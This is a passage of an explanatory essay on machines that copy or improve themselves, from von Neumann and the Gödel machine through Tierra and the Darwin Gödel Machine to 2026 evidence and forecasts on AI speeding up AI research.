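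*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) finds that algorithmic information alone cannot define self-reproduction, because sometimes the only difference between construction and copying is what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose a machine with a tape ends up beside an identical machine with an identical tape. Either the machine followed its tape, or some process duplicated the whole pattern directly. One could find out which by changing the tape's description of the device D and running the process again. If the machine follows its tape, the offspring's body will have a different device, while a direct copy will have the old one.

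The paper's definition therefore combines interventions of this kind with a measure of how much information the grid's rules supply. The claim that a complete version of von Neumann's machine satisfies the conditions for the definition is still a conjecture.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a general way for a program to tell good changes from bad ones, which the constructions described so far lack. His machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help.

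The machine's initial software contains a method for solving problems, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, what is known about the environment, the resources computation uses, the goal, and the initial software itself. The machine spends part of its time on its ordinary work and the rest searching for a program that would rewrite its software, along with a proof that making this change now has a better expected result than leaving the software as it is. When it finds both, it runs the program, which may replace any part of the software, including the axioms and the proof searcher.

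The machine doesn't simply take the first change that looks helpful, because keeping its current software includes continuing to search. Suppose it has 1,000 hours left and completes 10 tasks an hour. It could switch now to a version that completes 12, but if it waits 10 hours, it will find one that completes 20.

| Choice | Tasks completed in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Wait, and switch after 10 hours | 10 × 10 + 990 × 20 = 19,900 |
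| Switch now to a version that stops searching | 1,000 × 12 = 12,000 |
| Switch now to a version that keeps searching and finds the same improvement | 10 × 12 + 990 × 20 = 19,920 |

The last case is the only one in which the machine could prove that switching now is better. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem generalises this reasoning to show that any change the machine makes is at least as good as waiting for the alternatives it could have found later.

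The design includes a means of selecting improvements, which von Neumann's lacks. It supports claim (4) if the axioms are correct and the machine finds a proof. It also gives some support to claim (5), because the machine can replace its proof searcher with a better one and so find later improvements faster.

But "optimal" is relative to the axioms, the available resources and the initial proof searcher. A machine that never finds a useful proof never changes, yet it satisfies the theorem just as well as one that improves a thousand times. Some helpful changes may have no proof, by Gödel's incompleteness results, and others may have proofs too long to find. The time needed to search through all proofs in order of length grows exponentially with length. If each extra binary digit doubles the work, a proof 100 digits longer takes about 10³⁰ times as long to find. Schmidhuber reduces this time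 by searching for short programs that print long proofs, but he does not show that useful proofs will be short enough, or that the improvements will get larger.

### Relying on a successor's proofs

Another difficulty arises when the new version will itself make decisions by proving theorems. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI.

Suppose a machine acts only after proving, in some system of axioms T, that the action is safe. Suppose it can build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The first machine cannot check all the successor's future proofs without doing the successor's work, so it needs a general principle that whatever T proves safe really is safe.

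The logician Martin Löb had shown in 1955 that T cannot prove this principle. By his theorem, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves S. So if T proved "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 is true", it would also prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable, and so a parent cannot prove this about a successor that uses the same system.

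The parent can accept a successor that uses a weaker system. In the line of theorem provers described earlier, T₁₀ has an axiom that T₉ is consistent. This lets a machine that uses T₁₀ trust T₉'s proof of a statement such as "this program never deletes the file". If the statement were false, some run of the program would delete the file, and T₉ could verify that run. T₉ would then be inconsistent, contrary to the axiom. So a machine that uses T₁₀ can accept a successor that uses T₉, which can accept one that uses T₈. After ten steps the line reaches T₀ and has no more such axioms.

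A machine can build a successor that proves more than the machine can, or it can prove that its successor's system is consistent, but it can't do both if the successor's system includes the machine's own.

This obstacle limits guaranteed improvement more than improvement itself. A parent can still prove particular facts about a successor, such as that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one in fewer steps. It can also accept a successor on good evidence instead of proof, as practical systems named after the Gödel machine do when they test changes on benchmarks. People likewise rely on arithmetic without first proving its consistency from something more certain. However, a successor accepted on evidence may be worse than its parent even if it passes every test.

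Yampolskiy mentions another obstacle, the procrastination paradox. Suppose a machine must eventually make a certain change but may postpone it whenever it can prove that a later version will make it. If every version postpones the change for this reason, no version ever makes it. Yampolskiy writes that this will prevent a system from modifying its code, but the paradox arises only if waiting has no downside. In the example with 1,000 hours, each hour of delay in switching from 10 tasks an hour to 12 loses two tasks, so the machine has a reason to switch at once.

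## What happens when programs copy or rewrite themselves?

Experiments can test what the theorems leave open: whether successors do better at a task (claim 4), whether they do better at designing successors (claim 5), and whether the gains continue (claim 6). Anyone can copy a program in moments, so if improvement stops, the cause is not difficulty in copying.

### Barricelli's numbers

The earliest experiments ran on the computer that von Neumann's group built in Princeton. Nils Aall Barricelli, who had lectured in physics at Oslo, arrived in January 1953 and worked night shifts, when the machine was free from defence work. *From Idea to Reality* describes his experiments in detail.

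Barricelli assumed that his organisms could reproduce, without trying to explain how a machine could do so, and looked for the simplest rules under which they would become more complex. His world was a row of squares, each either empty or holding a small whole number. At every step, a number copied itself into the square as many places away as its value. A 3 copied itself three squares in one direction, and a −3 three squares in the other. If two copies landed in the same square, the rules replaced them with a different number, which served as a mutation.

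Barricelli's rules allowed numbers to reproduce and pass on variations, but they produced only limited evolution. The row of numbers could settle into a stable state, and Barricelli concluded that no amount of mutation would turn the numbers into "anything more complex than plain numbers".

Barricelli then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number in a particular place nearby. After that, only groups of numbers could keep reproducing, and such groups formed. Some repaired damage to themselves, and some lived as parasites. Over thousands of generations, one dominant kind of group replaced another. When Barricelli made successful kinds compete, he found that evolution had improved their ability to survive. Von Neumann's automata would probably have wrecked each other in such encounters.

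In 1959 and 1960, Barricelli tried to make the groups good at a task he had chosen, the game Tac Tix, in which two players take turns removing counters from a board. Groups that tried to copy a number into the same square now had to play for it, and a fixed code translated sixteen consecutive numbers in each group into its strategy.

In several of the 1960 runs, a growing share of the groups played with at least some skill. *From Idea to Reality* reports that other runs did not show this, and that in at least one, a parasite evolved that disrupted any further improvement in its host. The successful runs are modest evidence for claim (4). Skill spread in them because winning games helped a group reproduce, but parasites could also reproduce, and the rules gave skilled players no advantage over successful parasites.

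Barricelli's runs do not support claim (5). The rules for copying, for mutation and for turning numbers into a strategy were all outside the organisms, so no group could evolve a better way of producing improved groups. In 1987 Barricelli suggested replacing the game with organisms that could evolve their own working parts, such as membranes, and so control their surroundings, but he left the programming to someone else.

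### Programs that got shorter, and programs that arose from noise

The ecologist Thomas Ray's Tierra (1991) replaced Barricelli's numbers with short programs that copied themselves within a shared memory. Errors changed some of the copies. When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, usually the oldest first. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions and took 839 steps to copy itself.

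Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared that had lost the copying routine and used a neighbour's instead. Some hosts became resistant, and others began to exploit the parasites. The shortest program that could still copy itself unaided had 22 instructions and made a copy in 146 steps.

Reproduction in Tierra became nearly six times as efficient while the programs lost almost three-quarters of their length. Programs succeeded by leaving copies, and many of the changes that evolved let them do so with less computation. The relations between programs did become more complex. But long runs tended to settle into variations on the same few tricks, and a program of 22 instructions cannot get much shorter.

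Ray and Barricelli both built the ability to reproduce into their systems. In 2024, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues showed that it can arise without a designer. They started with about 131,000 strings of 64 random bytes, which could be run as programs in a language with ten instructions. Their system repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could overwrite its own text, and separated the halves. In about 40% of runs, programs that copied themselves onto the strings they were joined to appeared within 16,000 rounds and spread through the population. This happened even without random mutation, because the programs changed each other's text.

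In the online chapter published by Antikythera, Agüera y Arcas writes that the later mergers between these programs have all the features of major evolutionary transitions. The experiment is good evidence that copying can start by itself, but it provides less evidence about improvement. Each string stayed 64 bytes long, so none could hold more than 512 bits, and there was no outside task at which later programs could do better than earlier ones.

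### Agents that edit their own code

All these programs changed blindly. A language model can instead read a program, identify a fault and propose a repair. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this ability to build a practical variant of Schmidhuber's machine that tests whether a change helps instead of proving it.

Their system starts with one coding agent, which is a language model together with the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the AI company Anthropic. Each round has four steps:

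1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive has some chance.
2. A model examines the parent's test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

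The last condition excludes what von Neumann would have called sterile offspring. The archive also keeps agents that score worse than their parents, because a change that looks bad at first can be useful later. In one run, scores dipped twice along the line leading to the best agent, at rounds 4 and 56.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of Python problems from real software projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. They also tested whether the improvements still worked with a different model or on the other benchmark.

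| Test | First agent solved | Best evolved agent solved |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with OpenAI's o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The last four rows matter because an agent could have learned only the quirks of one model or one test. The gains mostly carried over, so this is good evidence for claim (4). The improvements were ordinary engineering. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a single piece of text, and make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best.

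A comparison run in which the original agent made all the changes, so that better agents never designed their successors, bears on claim (5). Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This suggests that the evolved agents were better at modifying agents. Zhang and colleagues explain that editing an agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing itself. That is plausible for small features like these, though fixing a known bug is not the same skill as thinking of a better design.

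The evidence for claim (6) is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues report that the gains continued, but not that they accelerated, and leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The language model, the benchmark, and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stayed the same throughout. The agents could only make better use of a model that people had trained. The best of them still scored below the leading commercial systems at the time.

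Later systems have made more of the process editable. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the system rewrite the procedure it uses to modify itself, which is close to what Good called learning of type II. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), this approach has produced gains in more than one domain. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search chooses parents. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it uses a measure based on clades, which in biology are groups made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. Such a measure is sensible because the agent with the best score may not have the best offspring. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share their experience, so that a discovery in one line can help another.

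These systems combine von Neumann's two suggestions for evolution. They have populations, inheritance and selection, but the variations are deliberate, because a language model writes the changes to the code that each agent inherits.

### AI that designs experiments

AI companies spend most of their effort improving the language model, which the Darwin Gödel Machine did not change. They improve it through research rather than breeding. People and AI systems think of a change, test it in an experiment and keep it if it works. This work is therefore evidence about deliberate design, which von Neumann's machine does not model.

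*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of this work, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. It used eight research tasks, such as selecting data to train a small language model. The model being tested described each experiment, and a separate AI coder, always the same one, carried it out. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert attempt.

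The main measure is a multiplier for how much computing a model saves. A model that needs 20 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

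That looks like the acceleration that claim (6) predicts. But the final scores, ignoring how quickly the models reached them, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration.

Both trends can hold at once if extra computing brings diminishing returns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert finishes with a score of 1 and each doubling of computing adds 0.1. A model twice as efficient reaches the expert's score in half the time but finishes at only 1.1, and one four times as efficient finishes at 1.2. The efficiency trend is the more relevant one for judging how fast research can go with limited computers, but it is a weaker guide to how good the results will be.

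The tasks were also easier to score than most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The multiplier for an older model, Opus 4.5, fell by about the same proportion, so there is no sign that the trend would be slower on messier problems. However, the sample is small and neither drop was statistically significant.

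None of the 540 solutions that models submitted contained a component that was new to the literature. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined known methods. A search through about 1,600 further experiments found no new components either. None of the experts' solutions met the standard for invention, so the result doesn't show that the models lack something human researchers have. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention. The finding leaves open whether the recent trend can continue once the known methods run out.

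### Choosing what to work on

*TasteVal* gave every model its problem, but an AI that improved AI on its own would have to choose what to work on. Models do worse at choosing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers.

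*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with papers that people later published in the same four areas. The agents fell well short of the human communities. They were better at finding the general directions researchers would take than at turning those directions into the specific approaches researchers would pursue.

Both benchmarks treat human judgement as correct. A model whose ideas were better than the field's would also score badly, so these results don't establish that the models' choices would lead to worse research. They show that research involves more than the skill *TasteVal* measures.

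### Whether AI is already speeding up AI

A more direct test is whether a company that uses such models now makes faster progress. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) describes an 11-week study of this question that METR conducted at Anthropic in 2026. METR's researchers examined internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

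This is the best evidence so far for claim (5), although people and AI systems did the designing together. The size of the effect is uncertain. METR estimated that the pace had risen by a factor of between 1.1 and 2.9, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and including models from other companies reduced the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check much of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

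How much of the speed-up came from AI is in dispute too. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not explain it. But researchers also need computers for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to buy more of them. Tadepalli uses a model in which

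software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental computing^0.45.

If AI doubles a company's effective labour and the company also doubles its experimental computing, progress is twice as fast. With the extra labour alone, it would be only 1.46 times as fast. After allowing for the contribution from computing, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

If AI is the reason the company bought the computers, it arguably still deserves credit for the past year's speed-up. But a company can rewrite its software far more quickly than it can build data centres, so a speed-up that needs ever more computers is weaker support for a future explosion in software alone.

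### The forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treated METR's result as a reason to expect an intelligence explosion soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had progressed at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, they had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026, even in their most aggressive forecast.

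They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when restricted to the cases that match the 1.7 figure, or a later date if they also require a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

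These methods are not fully independent. Several extend recent trends at Anthropic, and METR's estimate was the largest single influence on the forecast. If Tadepalli is right about the computers, the 1.7 figure is too high. But some of the extrapolations give 2027 or 2028 without assuming that automation will speed up progress any further, so a superhuman researcher could arrive soon even if claim (6) were false. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the stronger forecast conditional on that claim: if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

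Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI self-improvement will compound enough to run away. In a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil said the main disagreement was whether better AI could keep speeding up research with a fixed stock of computers and roughly fixed data. The feedback would have to continue through many tenfold improvements before it faded. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak for much confidence in this and gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

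Erdil's doubt is reasonable, since a doubled pace over some months cannot show that the feedback would continue through many tenfold improvements. The doubt is consistent with AI speeding up research, and Patel notes that neither of them considered the gap between their probabilities huge.

*TasteVal* suggests that whether progress in algorithms can sustain itself is a close question. In an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, it does so only if each one-point gain on a general scale of AI capability raises research effort by about 17%. They estimated the actual increase at about 9%, but left out improvements in choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate from the recent trend that those improvements make experimental computing about 16% more productive per point.

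This counts only for the share of research spending that goes on experiments directed by AI, so it can't simply be added to the 9%. With AI directing everything, progress would sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.
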